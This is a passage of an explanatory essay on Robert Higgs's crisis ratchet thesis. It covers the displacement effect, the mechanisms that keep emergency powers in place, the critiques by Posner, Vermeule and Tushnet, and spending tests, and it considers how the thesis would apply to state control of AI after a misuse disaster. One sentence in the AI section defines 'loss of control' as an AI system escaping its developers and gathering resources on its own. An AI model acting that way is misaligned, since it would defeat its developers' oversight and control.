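# The crisis ratchet thesis and state control of AI after a disaster

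## What the crisis ratchet thesis claims

According to the crisis ratchet thesis, governments gain power in national emergencies, such as wars and depressions, and give up only part of it afterward. The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US federal government came to control so much of the economy in the twentieth century. A ratchet is a toothed wheel that can turn only one way. The metaphor is slightly inexact, because in Higgs's account government power does shrink after each crisis, often by a lot.

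Higgs held a chair at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania when the book came out. In 1994 he moved to the Independent Institute, a think tank, and he edited its journal for seventeen years. Coyne's *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* introduces a 2024 volume of essays on his work from the Mercatus Center, a university research centre that promotes market-oriented ideas. Higgs is hostile to big government, and so are many of the people who have built on his work. Their politics don't settle whether the thesis is right, because it is a claim about history that someone who welcomes a larger state could also accept.

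Two British economists had earlier proposed a similar idea, aiming to explain the growth of the state without praising or condemning it. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that government spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. It rose in jumps, peaking around wars and settling at a higher level after each world war. They explained this by a "displacement effect". In quiet times, voters' settled idea of how much tax is tolerable holds spending down. In a war they accept taxes they would have refused before, and they go on paying them afterwards. Wars also make governments and citizens aware of social problems they had overlooked, such as bad housing and poor health, and the new revenue can be spent on these. War debts and armies did not account for the whole rise. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*,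 a chapter of the same book, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) excluded debt interest, war pensions, war damage compensation and defence, and found that spending per head still rose from £9.7 in 1938 to £15.5 in 1950, in 1900 prices.

### The crisis hypothesis and its five stages

In his crisis hypothesis, which covers more than spending, Higgs proposes that under certain conditions national emergencies lead a government to extend its control over the market economy or to replace parts of the market outright. Emergencies increase the demand for controls because frightened citizens want the government to "do something" quickly. They also increase the supply, because officials have more freedom than usual to follow their own preferences when few people outside government know enough to contest a plan and there is little patience for debate. Felix Frankfurter, later a justice of the Supreme Court,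 complained in 1932 that anyone who asked for discussion of an emergency measure got a reputation as an obstructionist.

Higgs (1985) divided a full episode into five stages in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, an article that became part of the book's argument.

1. **Normality.** Before the crisis, government is already growing at some ordinary rate.
2. **Expansion.** The crisis breaks out and government grows suddenly, taking on new tasks and new authority.
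3. **Maturity.** Government stays at or near its crisis peak.
4. **Retrenchment.** The emergency passes and government withdraws some of the measures, but it stops short of the level that ordinary growth would have reached by then.
5. **New normality.** Ordinary growth resumes from the higher starting point.

American railways went through something like this in the First World War. The federal government ran them from 1918 to 1920 and then handed them back. The law that returned them also created a Railway Labor Board to mediate disputes between the companies and their workers, so the government kept a role in the industry's labour relations.

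Higgs's schematic version shows government growing at the same rate in the first and last stages and staying constant at the peak. He said that these simplifications were historically doubtful and that his argument did not depend on them. He insisted that government must grow sharply in the crisis and then shrink substantially. It must settle above the counterfactual path, the course government power would have taken without the crisis, and stay above it indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis.

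The thesis requires that state power grow at least as fast after the crisis as it would have without one. If it grew more slowly, it would eventually return to the level it would have reached anyway, and the crisis's effect would have been temporary, however long it lasted. So evidence that a power survived for five years after a war is weaker support for the thesis than it looks.

### Ideology

The words "under certain conditions" in the hypothesis refer largely to what people believe. Higgs defined ideology as "a somewhat coherent, rather comprehensive belief system about social relations" and gave it two roles.

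Ideology first matters before the crisis, because people call on the government to act only if they already think that acting is part of its role. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration kept the dollar on the gold standard out of a commitment to "sound money", and lost much political support for it. In the depression of the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's administration took the country off gold. The Progressive Era, the reform period of the early twentieth century, came between the two. Higgs argued that by its end political and business elites had come to insist on an active government, and that the full ratchet has operated in the United States only since then.

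The crisis then changes people's beliefs. Coyne lists three ways Higgs thought this happened. The government repeals some of its emergency measures, which calms the fear that it will keep them all. Some people benefit from the new arrangements and come to view them favourably. Officials also get better at running controls, so the controls annoy people less. Higgs added that citizens in the Second World War saw the government decide who could have rubber and aluminium while elections and churches carried on as before, and many concluded that the old warnings about controls had been exaggerated. People born later have no memory of the earlier arrangement.

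The public is therefore readier to accept controls in the next emergency than it was in the last. Higgs acknowledged that a crisis can also have the opposite effect, because opponents of big government may see their fears come true and campaign harder. He thought historians had to settle case by case which tendency had won. Other writers give more weight to officials and interest groups defending their gains.

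### Scale and scope

Government can grow in scale, which is how much it spends and how many people it employs, and in scope, which is the range of things it has power to do. Higgs cared more about scope, and his favourite illustration was an army.

A government that needs soldiers can raise taxes and offer wages high enough to attract them. This increases its scale, perhaps enormously, but it could already tax and hire. If it drafts them instead, it gains a new power over people's lives. Similarly, it can buy steel or rubber at the market price or take them ahead of everyone else. Higgs thought that governments in the big emergencies of the twentieth century preferred drafting people and taking materials because this hides the cost. Everybody sees a tax bill, but the wages that a conscript would have earned elsewhere appear in no budget, so the public puts up with a policy that it might have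 rejected had it seen the full price.

Government budgets can understate the growth of state power or show it late. Conscripting an army costs the treasury less than raising one of the same size from volunteers, so spending grows less even though the state has taken more power. Higgs points out in *Government Growth*, a short survey for general readers, that the Social Security Act of 1935 widened federal powers at once but took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. A researcher who looked only at spending would therefore look for the cause in the 1950s.

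In that survey he separates scope, the number of matters a government tries to influence, from power, its ability to apply force effectively. The two usually change together, and "scope" here refers to both.

Scope is hard to measure because nobody has a good unit for it. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complained that fellow economists kept reading his thesis as one about spending, because spending produces data they know how to analyse. As an example of what spending data would miss, he cited a generation of ambitious lawyers and academics who worked in the War Department and elsewhere in government during the Second World War, acquired a taste for power there, and went on to shape American foreign policy for decades.

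That is a fair point, but it makes the thesis harder to test. A historian has to judge how much a statute, a court ruling or a network of former officials has added to the state's power, and two careful historians could judge differently. In the 1985 article, Higgs assumed that an ideal index of scope would show the ratchet, based on the history in his book. Statistical tests of spending can therefore confirm or weaken the claim about the state's size, but they have little bearing on the claim about its scope.

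### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical index of government control over an industry stands at 100 when a crisis begins. Without the crisis, the index would have risen gradually to 104 by the time of the peak and 110 by the time things settled down. These numbers are invented.

| | Actual control | Counterfactual path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| At the peak | 200 | 104 | 96 |
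| After retrenchment | 130 | 110 | 20 |

The ratchet is 20 points, the difference between the level of control after the crisis, 130, and the 110 it would have reached without the crisis. Comparing 130 with the pre-crisis level of 100 gives 30 points, which overstates the ratchet by half because it includes the 10 points that would have come anyway.

The retained share is the fraction of the crisis expansion that survived. At its peak, the crisis had added 200 − 104 = 96 points, of which 20 remain, so the retained share is 20/96, or about 21%. The before-and-after method would give 30 points kept out of 100 gained, or 30%.

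The error can be worse than this. Had control settled at 110, the before-and-after method would still show a gain of 10 points, though the crisis would have left nothing behind. Had it settled at 105, the method would show a gain of 5 when government had in fact ended up with less control than it would have had in a quiet decade. And the error grows with time. Let both paths rise in proportion until the counterfactual one reaches 120, and actual control will be about 142. The simple comparison now shows 42 points, and the true difference is about 22. (If government had been shrinking before the crisis, the method would err in the other direction. That is rarely the situation in the twentieth century.)

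These calculations assume that we know the middle column, which we never do. Peacock and Wiseman admitted that nobody can know what Britain's government would have spent had there been no wars. Higgs's usual method is to extend the growth rate from before the crisis, which is reasonable but still a guess. A different guess changes the size of the ratchet even though what the government did stays the same. If ordinary growth would have sped up after the peak and carried control to 125, the ratchet in the example is only 5 points and the retained share about 5%. If growth would have stalled at 104, the ratchet is 26 points and the retained share 27%.

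Higgs thought stalling was a real possibility. Several scholars have argued that high taxes during the world wars got Americans used to the taxes that later paid for the welfare state. If so, the "ordinary" growth of government after 1945 came partly from the wars, and extending the earlier trend underestimates the effect of the crisis. He offered this as a conjecture, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

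### What Higgs does not claim

Higgs argues that governments give back some of the power they gain in a crisis, though popular versions of the thesis often claim they never do. Retrenchment is one of his five stages, and he writes that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended. In the example, control falls by 70 points from its peak. A list of repealed emergency laws therefore doesn't refute the thesis. A list of surviving laws doesn't prove it either, since some of them might have been passed without the crisis. Retrenchment counts against the thesis only if control returns all the way to the counterfactual path.

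He also does not claim that every crisis produces a ratchet. In the piece for the Independent Institute, he scorned economists who rejected the thesis because it did not fit every country in every period. His own example of an exception is the 1890s, when pressure to expand government was resisted. Allowing exceptions is sensible as history, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If a crisis without a ratchet can always be put down to the wrong ideological conditions, no crisis could count against the thesis. It can still be tested if those conditions are identified separately, from what politicians, judges and business leaders were saying before the crisis began. Using the thesis for prediction requires doing this first.

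Higgs doesn't trace all growth of government to crises, and government is already growing in the first stage of his account. He names industrialisation, the move to cities, wider voting rights and the spread of socialist and Progressive ideas among the causes. He also notes that Bismarck's Germany began compulsory social insurance in the 1880s to draw workers away from revolutionary socialism, which he doesn't attribute to a war or depression. He disagrees with economists who discard the crisis years as outliers and study only the smooth trend. In his view, each crisis alters the trend that follows it, and that trend shapes the country's condition when the next crisis begins.

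### The question for AI

An AI misuse disaster is an event in which people use AI to cause mass casualties or damage on the scale of a major natural disaster, for instance by building a biological weapon with knowledge that a model gave them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets much the same threshold for an "AI catastrophe", with a rough minimum of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. Its category is wider because it also includes loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developers and gathers resources on its own. The thesis suggests that a misuse disaster would bring a burst of new state powers over AI, followed by a partial retreat. But state control of AI is already increasing without such a disaster. China requires security assessments before many generative AI services reach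 the public, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Some of the controls in force ten years after a disaster would therefore have arrived anyway. Assessing the thesis requires estimating how far a disaster would raise state control above the level it would otherwise have reached, and how much of that difference would remain after the danger had receded.

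## Why powers might outlast an emergency

Most of the reason for emergency powers disappears when the emergency ends, so a ratchet exists only if something keeps part of the new power in place afterward. In a 2010 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the Australian economist John Quiggin wrote that a ratchet is in a stable position at any given moment. Moderate effort moves it one way, but moving it back means breaking the mechanism. The thesis must therefore explain why governments take powers in a crisis, which hardly anyone disputes, and also why giving them back is harder than taking them.

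*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009), a Mercatus Center paper written during the financial crisis, is the fullest attempt to explain why powers might outlast an emergency. In ordinary politics, Higgs argues, nearly every important proposal has organised supporters and opponents, and the opponents can usually block it. He compares the proposals to logs jammed in a river. A crisis breaks the jam because a frightened public demands action and each interest group drops its objections to the others' plans in return for getting its own. When the crisis ends, the jam forms again. Higgs doesn't press the point, but the jam should then protect the new measures, because proposals to repeal them also meet organised opposition.

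### Staff, beneficiaries, laws and habits

Some of those opponents work for the government. An agency created in a crisis hires and promotes people, and the end of the crisis threatens their jobs and budget. They then look for another danger or task that the agency could handle, and the agency survives if the legislators who oversee it accept the new justification. For example, the US War Finance Corporation steered capital to war industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managers turned to financing farm exports to Europe.

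Higgs gives a larger example from 1945, when the US armed forces faced a fall in funding from more than 40% of GDP towards the 1% or so they had received in 1940. Hundreds of generals and admirals would have had to retire, and Higgs is not surprised that military leaders quickly saw a need for a large force to face the Soviet Union. The example is weaker than he suggests because, as he admits in a footnote, the Soviet Union did threaten many people in Europe and Asia. The leaders could have been right about the threat even though their careers depended on it.

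The effect can last even if the agency closes, because the people who worked there carry it with them. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a 2008 post on the History News Network website, Higgs gives the example of the lawyers and academics who served in government during the Second World War, quoting Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. They took home contacts, beliefs and a taste for power. Higgs names Dean Acheson, John McCloy, Robert Lovett and McGeorge Bundy, who went on to direct American policy in the Cold War. In this account, wartime service created a network of like-minded people who shaped later policy, and no law needed to stay in force. This is very hard to test, because men like these might have gone into government anyway. Part of their outlook was also older than the war, since Higgs describes Stimson as a link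 between them and the American imperialists of the 1890s.

Some measures may survive even if nobody likes them. A reader who replied to Quiggin's post gave the example of guards subjecting Guantánamo prisoners to sensory deprivation in transit. He guessed that most of the political elite would have called the practice silly. But an official who relaxes a security rule gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and takes the blame if something does. This is only a blog comment, but the incentive it describes is real.

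Outside government, firms and voters may gain from a measure. Higgs describes an "iron triangle" of the congressional committees that fund a programme, the bureau that runs it and the private groups that profit from it. Each beneficiary has a lot to lose from repeal, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that few campaign against it. He adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. Farm support in the United States began in 1933 as an emergency measure. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1936, but Congress passed replacements, and the Department of Agriculture still supports farm incomes and prices.

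But beneficiaries don't always want to keep emergency help. Higgs cited a May 2009 newspaper report that many of the government's financial rescue measures were starting to look permanent, but according to the same report, some big banks were trying to pay their rescue money back. The Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013. Help that comes with conditions probably creates fewer defenders than a farm subsidy does.

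Laws and court rulings stay in force without anyone having to defend them. Higgs ranks what an opportunist can gain from a crisis by how hard it is to undo, from new personnel, through new policies, agencies and statutes, to court decisions. Congress can pass a law much more easily than it can repeal one, since a single senator can hold up a bill and the public is rarely interested in repeal. A ruling that the Constitution permits an emergency measure is even harder to remove, and governments can cite it in normal times. Higgs's examples are the Supreme Court's approval of conscription and rent control around the First World War.

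Judges can limit this effect. According to *Holmes on Emergencies*, Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. treated the existence and duration of an emergency as questions of fact. A court can then defer to the government at first and later find that the emergency is over, which removes the legal basis for a law that depended on it. The article calls this "ex post sunsetting". Holmes wrote the 1921 opinion that upheld rent control in Washington, and three years later he wrote that a law depending on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. This kind of precedent lets the government use emergency powers in the next emergency but not between emergencies.

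Finally, people get used to government impositions. Higgs grew up in the 1950s, when the young men he knew thought about the military draft much as they thought about being hit by a drunk driver, and nearly everyone who was called up went. People had come to accept an imposition that would have seemed outrageous in the 1920s. But habit sustained the draft only while its burden was small enough. Higgs notes that attitudes changed once the Vietnam War began, and the government stopped drafting men in 1973.

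### Is there a mechanism?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, then both law professors at the University of Chicago, attacked the ratchet theory in a dispute over whether courts should defer to the executive in an emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, civil libertarians urged American courts to hold the government to its usual constitutional limits, and one reason they gave was that the government would not give up its emergency powers afterward. Ackerman (2004), a Yale law professor, feared a cycle in which each attack brought another round of repressive laws. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defended the courts' practice of deferring to the executive in wartime. The ratchet theory, which Higgs used to argue against big government, was an obstacle to their case.

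Critics of the ratchet thesis object first that it has no mechanism that lets state power grow but stops it from shrinking. They argue that if voters and judges were willing to loosen constitutional protections for the sake of security when the danger was high, they should be willing to restore them when the danger is low.

The chains in Higgs's account partly explain why powers might outlast an emergency, and the logjam explains the most. Powers can grow without a force that always pushes in one direction, as long as change comes more easily in a crisis than in quiet times and crises mostly push towards more power. Inertia then keeps what the crisis put in place.

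But inertia also protects limits on government, and quiet periods don't last forever. Another reader of Quiggin's post objected that the United States had gone through earlier waves of repression, in the Palmer raids on radicals in 1919 and 1920 and under McCarthyism in the 1950s, and that each had provoked a reaction. In the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal and a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, Congress cut back the executive's powers, which shows that scandals can overcome inertia too. Quiggin noted that Australia was then removing some of the most objectionable parts of its 2005 anti-terrorism laws. So inertia can preserve emergency powers, but whether it raises state power over a century depends on how often wars and attacks occur compared with exposed abuses.

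Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, also questioned the claim that emergencies expand state power. He examined three laws that followed terrorist attacks and found that each gave the executive much less than it had requested.

- Three days after September 11, the White House wanted authority to use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress limited it to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them.
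- The administration's draft of the Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers, would have let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review. Congress allowed seven days and added a right of review.
- After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government proposed raising the maximum detention of terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90. The House of Commons refused, and settled on 28.

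Vermeule concedes that the requests were partly opening bids, so the gap between request and result exaggerates how much the legislators resisted. In the British case, the limit still doubled. His argument also concerns how much power governments gain at the peak of an emergency, not how long they keep it. Even if Congress cut every request in half, the powers it granted could outlast the danger.

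Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar who replied to the 2003 article, agreed that the evidence for a ratchet was weak but disagreed about what was wrong with the theory. In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), he argued that officials respond to an emergency by enacting preferences they already held. Before the emergency, opponents kept those preferences in check. Afterwards the opponents fall silent, and officials can use the public's fear, or exaggerate the threat, to get what they wanted. Higgs, from the opposite end of the political spectrum, had noticed the same thing. He describes the Patriot Act as mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long sought, and says that the 1933 farm law was meant to last from the start, though its drafters presented it to Congress as an emergency measure.

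Tushnet was writing about why powers are adopted, but his account also suggests why they might persist. Officials who wanted a power before the crisis still want it when the danger passes, while those who took it only because of the danger have no motive to keep it. Historians could therefore check whether measures planned before a crisis are more likely to survive than improvised ones. The planned measures should also be vulnerable to a change of government, because new officials may have different preferences.

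### Would people see it coming?

The second complaint is that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of the people who consent. If people can see that governments never give powers back, they should count the permanent cost when deciding whether to grant them. They would then refuse bad bargains or insist on an end date. Quiggin made a similar point in the discussion under his post, that anyone who wants just a little more of a policy should be careful around a ratchet, since there is no remedy for getting too much. He added that people may not be that rational.

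Some legislators anticipate that emergency powers may outlast the emergency. House Republicans put end dates on many of the most disputed parts of the Patriot Act, over strong objections from the president's negotiators. This supports Posner and Vermeule, because panic alone would not explain such caution.

Foresight doesn't rule out a ratchet, though. Suppose a measure is worth 50 units to the country during an emergency, then does 2 units more harm than good each year for twenty years because nobody can get rid of it. A rational legislature that foresaw all of this would still adopt it, for a net gain of 10, although an end date that worked would have given the country the full 50. If the measure were going to last thirty years after the emergency, the later harm would total 60 and the legislature would refuse. Foresight therefore prevents only the ratchets whose later harm outweighs the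 emergency benefit.

The calculation also treats the country as one person. David Cole, a law professor who later became legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, has argued that the security measures governments adopt after attacks fall mainly on foreigners and minorities, while the majority that demands them gives up little. Even rational people who consent to a burden on others have little reason to think about how long it will last.

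Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, reply that democracy is no more likely to fail minorities in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct such failures during an emergency. If they are right, the case for judges to intervene in the middle of a crisis is weaker, but this doesn't support the claim that people would foresee the ratchet and refuse it. If majorities also neglect minorities in normal times, the people a measure burdens will have trouble getting it repealed after the crisis, when a ratchet would become apparent.

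### Technology, population and rights

Posner and Vermeule also say that the theory's defenders attribute changes to emergencies when the causes were slower. The American president has more power than he had a century ago, and they find long-term changes in technology and population a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies. A larger and more connected country gives its national government more to do, and an executive that must respond within hours to events abroad will gain authority over a legislature that meets to debate them.

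The civil libertarian version of the theory, as stated, compares the executive's power after an emergency with its power before, so it is open to the objection that power may have grown for other reasons, such as new technology. Higgs accepts that government would have grown anyway and measures the ratchet against that counterfactual path, so for him the objection is about the ratchet's size. If technology was pushing power up faster than he assumes, his counterfactual path is too low and he overestimates the ratchet. A crisis may also bring forward a change that would have happened later. If an attack leads to a surveillance law that would otherwise have passed ten years later, the attack makes a difference only for those ten years.

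Timing can help separate the two explanations, because population changes slowly. According to *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of US states during the COVID-19 pandemic, regulatory restrictions grew by 0.41% from 2019 to 2020 and by 0.72% from 2020 to 2021, mostly in states that Democrats governed. Population cannot have caused that jump. But the figures end while the pandemic was still going on, so they are evidence of a surge but cannot establish that the rules stayed, as the study's claim of ratcheting requires. Posner and Vermeule rested their alternative on plausibility and did not show how much technology and population contributed to the executive's growth. Their point is still a good reason to distrust long upward trends as evidence for a ratchet.

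They also point to the growth of individual rights, which seems to run against the theory. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the imprisonment of the socialist Eugene Debs for a speech against the war. Since 1969 it has protected such speech unless the speaker is inciting people to break the law at once. If every emergency reduced liberty a little, one would expect Americans to have less freedom of speech after two world wars and the Cold War than they had in 1914.

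This is a strong argument against the claim that emergencies wear away all liberties together. It is weaker against Higgs, whose thesis is about government's powers. Rights and powers can grow together, as when people become freer to say what they like about the government while it gains the power to read more of their correspondence. Cole argues that countries nearly always regret political repression after a crisis, and that judges should build that regret into constitutional law so that the government shows more restraint next time. Crises would then leave behind new limits as well as new powers. Posner and Vermeule call this hopeful theory the libertarian ratchet. They reject it too, and don't accept that rights grew through a ratchet process.

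### When keeping a power is a correction

Posner and Vermeule's last complaint is that, even if ratchets occur, it isn't clear that they are bad, because a government may keep a measure as a result of something it learned in the crisis. *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), their answer to Tushnet, uses the example of airline security. Before September 11, security procedures assumed that hijackers were not willing to die and could not fly the aircraft. The attacks showed that both assumptions were false. They also raised the value of better security, because a hijacking could now kill thousands of people and do billions of dollars of damage, where planners had expected hundreds of deaths and millions of dollars of damage. By that reckoning, airport security that was sensible in 2000 was too weak in 2002 and would still have been too weak once the fear had gone, so going back to the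 old procedures would have been a mistake.

Control that persists because of what people learned from a crisis still counts as a ratchet effect by definition, since it stays above the counterfactual path. But its cause is learning rather than the chains that Higgs describes. In the worked example, control settles at 130 when it would have reached 110 without the crisis. If a legislature with good information would now choose 122, then 12 of the 20 extra points are a correction, and only the other 8 need to be explained by a lobby, a bureau or a habit.

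Posner and Vermeule go further and list the good that emergencies have done. The American Civil War brought emancipation and the constitutional amendments that followed. The Great Depression brought social security and labour regulation. Women got the vote after the First World War and entered the workforce in large numbers during the Second. An emergency can free people from an unjust arrangement that ordinary politics could not change.

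Posner and Vermeule's list of half a dozen lasting changes that emergencies produced is a fair answer to Tushnet's pessimism, but it is hard to square with their earlier article, in which they argued that nothing keeps emergency changes in place. They could reply that these changes lasted because people went on wanting them, which requires no ratchet. Higgs would say that people went on wanting them partly because they had got used to them. Both sides describe a public whose preferences changed along with its circumstances, but Posner and Vermeule treat the change as a release from preferences that the old order had shaped, while Higgs treats it as habituation.

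Emancipation also differs from airline security because people already knew before the Civil War that slavery harmed the enslaved. The slave states had enough political power to protect slavery until secession and war removed that power. Tushnet distinguishes between two effects of an emergency: it can supply new information about a policy's costs and benefits, or it can loosen the constraints on policymakers. Only new information gives everyone, including former opponents, a reason to keep the measure. Where the constraints loosened, the measure may be as good as emancipation or as bad as its critics say, and its passage in a crisis doesn't show which.

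Asking whether a legislature with today's knowledge would adopt a measure afresh can help tell a correction from a leftover. Like the legislature Vermeule imagines, it should update its estimate of the risk as the evidence warrants and give the executive power to match. It should ignore the jobs and contracts that depend on the measure, but consider what has been learned since the crisis about how well the measure works. If it would pass the same law, keeping the law is a correction. If it would pass a narrower one, the ratchet has preserved the difference between the two. Screening for suicidal hijackers easily passes this test. An agency that has sought out a new mission may also pass, if that mission justifies having an agency.

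The test has to imagine an idealised legislature, because a real one is so gridlocked that it adopts hardly anything afresh. If we asked whether Congress would pass a law today, almost every old law would look like a leftover, including good ones. But the answer then depends on the idealised legislature's values. A libertarian and a social democrat will disagree about social security however much they both know. The test should also leave out setting-up costs that the government has already paid. Otherwise, agencies that are worth running but would not be worth building again would fail the test.

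Habit is harder to rule out as the reason a power lasts, because voters who have grown used to a power will say they would choose it. It helps to ask what fact the crisis revealed. Defenders of the airport security introduced after the September 11 attacks could point to hijackers who were ready to die and knew how to fly. Proof of that threat in 2000 would have persuaded a sceptic. Defenders who can say only that the public no longer minds have not identified anything the country learned.

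There may also be little evidence of whether an emergency measure is needed, because years without attacks could mean either that the measure prevented them or that the danger was never large. The agency that runs the measure often holds most of the information that could show which is true, and it may keep this information secret, as it might with controls on AI.

A vote on whether to renew emergency powers is the closest practical equivalent of the test. The disputed sections of the Patriot Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress modified them slightly, made most of them permanent and gave two a new end date in 2009. Legislators may have decided, with four years of evidence, that the powers were worth having, or no member may have wanted to be responsible for letting them lapse before another attack.

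## Whether government spending ratchets after crises

Economists have tested the ratchet thesis mostly on government budgets, because some countries have annual spending figures going back to the early nineteenth century. In these figures, a ratchet is easy to confuse with a change of trend. A ratchet raises the level of spending but leaves its growth rate roughly unchanged. In a change of trend, spending starts to grow faster for some longer-lasting reason, and a crisis at about the same time can look like the cause.

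### American spending since 1800

*Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe, 1993) examined US federal spending since 1800. The raw figures appear to contain four ratchets, at the Civil War, the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Holcombe made two corrections to test them. He accounted for war-related spending, so that the cost of a war would not count as growth in the rest of government. He also allowed for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last. Because budgets change slowly, ten high years after a war are much weaker evidence of a lasting shift than ten unrelated observations would be, and a test that ignores this will find ratchets too easily.

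After these corrections, Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression. Both occurred close to the time of a large increase in the underlying growth rate of federal spending early in the twentieth century. He thought this cast doubt on the ratchet theory, and that economists should instead ask why the underlying trend was so much steeper in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal* (Holcombe 1997), an essay for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, traced modern federal growth to the Progressive Era. Holcombe thought the federal government would probably be about as big without Franklin Roosevelt.

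Higgs can accept some of this, since he also thinks that attitudes to government changed in the Progressive Era. The dispute is over how fast federal spending would have grown after 1914 without the war and the Depression. If its growth was going to speed up anyway, a researcher who extends the nineteenth-century trend will attribute too much of the increase to the war. But if the war and the Depression caused the faster growth, the steeper trend is itself part of the ratchet, and probably a larger part than the jumps. We can't tell which is right from one change of trend in one country, with a world war and a depression both close by.

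Goff studied American data from 1889 to 1995 and found that jumps in government spending lasted, particularly after 1930. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, reply that cuts may last too, so spending ratchets upward only if the increases are larger or more frequent than the cuts, which Goff did not test.

### Transfers after the Second World War

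Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S*, found a ratchet around the Second World War, where Holcombe could not clearly identify one. They studied federal taxes and transfers, which include pensions, veterans' benefits and grants to the states, as shares of GDP. Their figures for the war years, with defence for comparison, are these:

| Share of GDP | Before the war | During the war | After the war |
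|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | just over 1.5% (1930s) | 43% (1944) | 6.8% (1948, the lowest of the first post-war years) |
| Federal revenues | 7.2% (1939) | 19.6% (1943) | 14.5% to about 18% |
| Federal transfers | 2% (1940) | under 1% (1943) | about 5% |

Revenues follow the pattern that Higgs describes. They rose by 12.4 points during the war and afterwards stayed between 7.3 and 10.8 points above the 1939 level, so the government kept 59% to 87% of the increase. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it may overstate the retained share.

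Transfers, by contrast, shrank during the war and grew afterwards. To test for a ratchet, Beetsma and his co-authors related each year's change in transfers to that year's change in defence spending, allowing increases in defence to have a different effect from cuts. They controlled for unemployment, the business cycle and the share of people aged 65 and over. Cuts in defence went with higher transfers, but increases had no significant effect. Without a ratchet, increases would have lowered transfers as much as cuts of the same size raised them. The estimates imply that the swings in defence spending between 1940 and 1950 left transfers almost 4% of GDP higher.

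The laws of the period support the same conclusion. The GI Bill of 1944 gave returning soldiers education, home loans and unemployment pay. Amendments in 1950 extended Social Security to about 10 million more people, and a retired worker's average monthly benefit rose from $26.00 to $43.86 in a year.

Beetsma and colleagues explain the result by bargaining in Congress. In their model, a fairly wealthy group of legislators decides which budget comes to a vote, and a poorer median voter can accept it or leave existing taxes in place. During the 1930s existing taxes were low, so the wealthy legislators could hold redistribution down. The war raised taxes above the level that even the median voter wanted. Both sides then gained from a package that cut taxes somewhat and spent part of the savings from defence on benefits. On this account, the war raised the money for redistribution that voters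 had wanted since the Depression. The explanation doesn't require voters to have grown used to high taxes, which was how Peacock and Wiseman explained their displacement effect.

The model implies that transfers would have stayed permanently lower without the war. The regressions cannot confirm this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Their results also depend on this one war. The ratchet remained when the three economists left out the Depression, but disappeared when they started the data in 1952. The defence cuts after Vietnam produced nothing comparable.

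A later test on the same American data makes the result look more fragile. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, separated years in which output per head grew by more than 1.5% from weaker years. In the strong years, each percentage point of GDP cut from defence was associated with a rise of about 0.20 points in transfers, compared with 0.12 in the weaker years. They conclude that the post-war boom amplified the ratchet. But once they let the effect vary with the economy, they could not detect a ratchet over the whole period from 1931 to 2002. They detected one only when they started in 1937, after the worst of the Depression. Leaving out 1931–36 had made no difference in the earlier study.

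### Why the American results differ

Holcombe asked whether total federal spending, after allowing for war-related costs, was higher than it would have been without the crisis. Beetsma's group asked whether one category of spending gained more from demobilisation than it had lost in mobilisation. A government can shift money from soldiers to pensioners without spending more overall, and a test of total spending will miss that change.

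How military costs are counted also matters. Even at its low point in 1948, defence spending was 6.8% of GDP, more than four times its share in the 1930s. Excluding war-related spending removes much of that increase, although a permanently larger army is one of Higgs's main examples of a ratchet. Veterans' benefits can count either as a cost of the war or as a new welfare programme. Beetsma's group included them, and say the ratchet remains without them. One of their two measures of transfers also leaves out "public aid", which in the 1930s meant mainly federal work programmes. This is reasonable for programmes that were meant to end with the Depression, but it lowers the pre-war figure and so makes the later increase look bigger.

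These choices may explain why Rockoff (1998) found little evidence of a ratchet in civilian spending around several American wars. Beetsma and colleagues contrast his result with that of Dudley and Witt, who found a permanent rise in the civilian share of spending in five countries, including the United States, after the First World War.

The tests also disagree about the First World War, but in the opposite direction. Holcombe found a clear ratchet there, while Cukierman, Beetsma and Giuliodori (2005), in *Wars, Redistribution and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found none in transfers, veterans' spending, taxes or revenues. Both results can be true, because total spending can settle at a higher level even if taxes and transfers respond equally to the build-up and the demobilisation. Cukierman, Beetsma and Giuliodori suggested that the Second World War was different because many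 more Americans could vote by the 1940s and because the Depression had changed people's ideas of social justice. Their point about the Depression resembles Higgs's claim that a crisis works through beliefs that people already hold.

### Britain, Sweden and Italy

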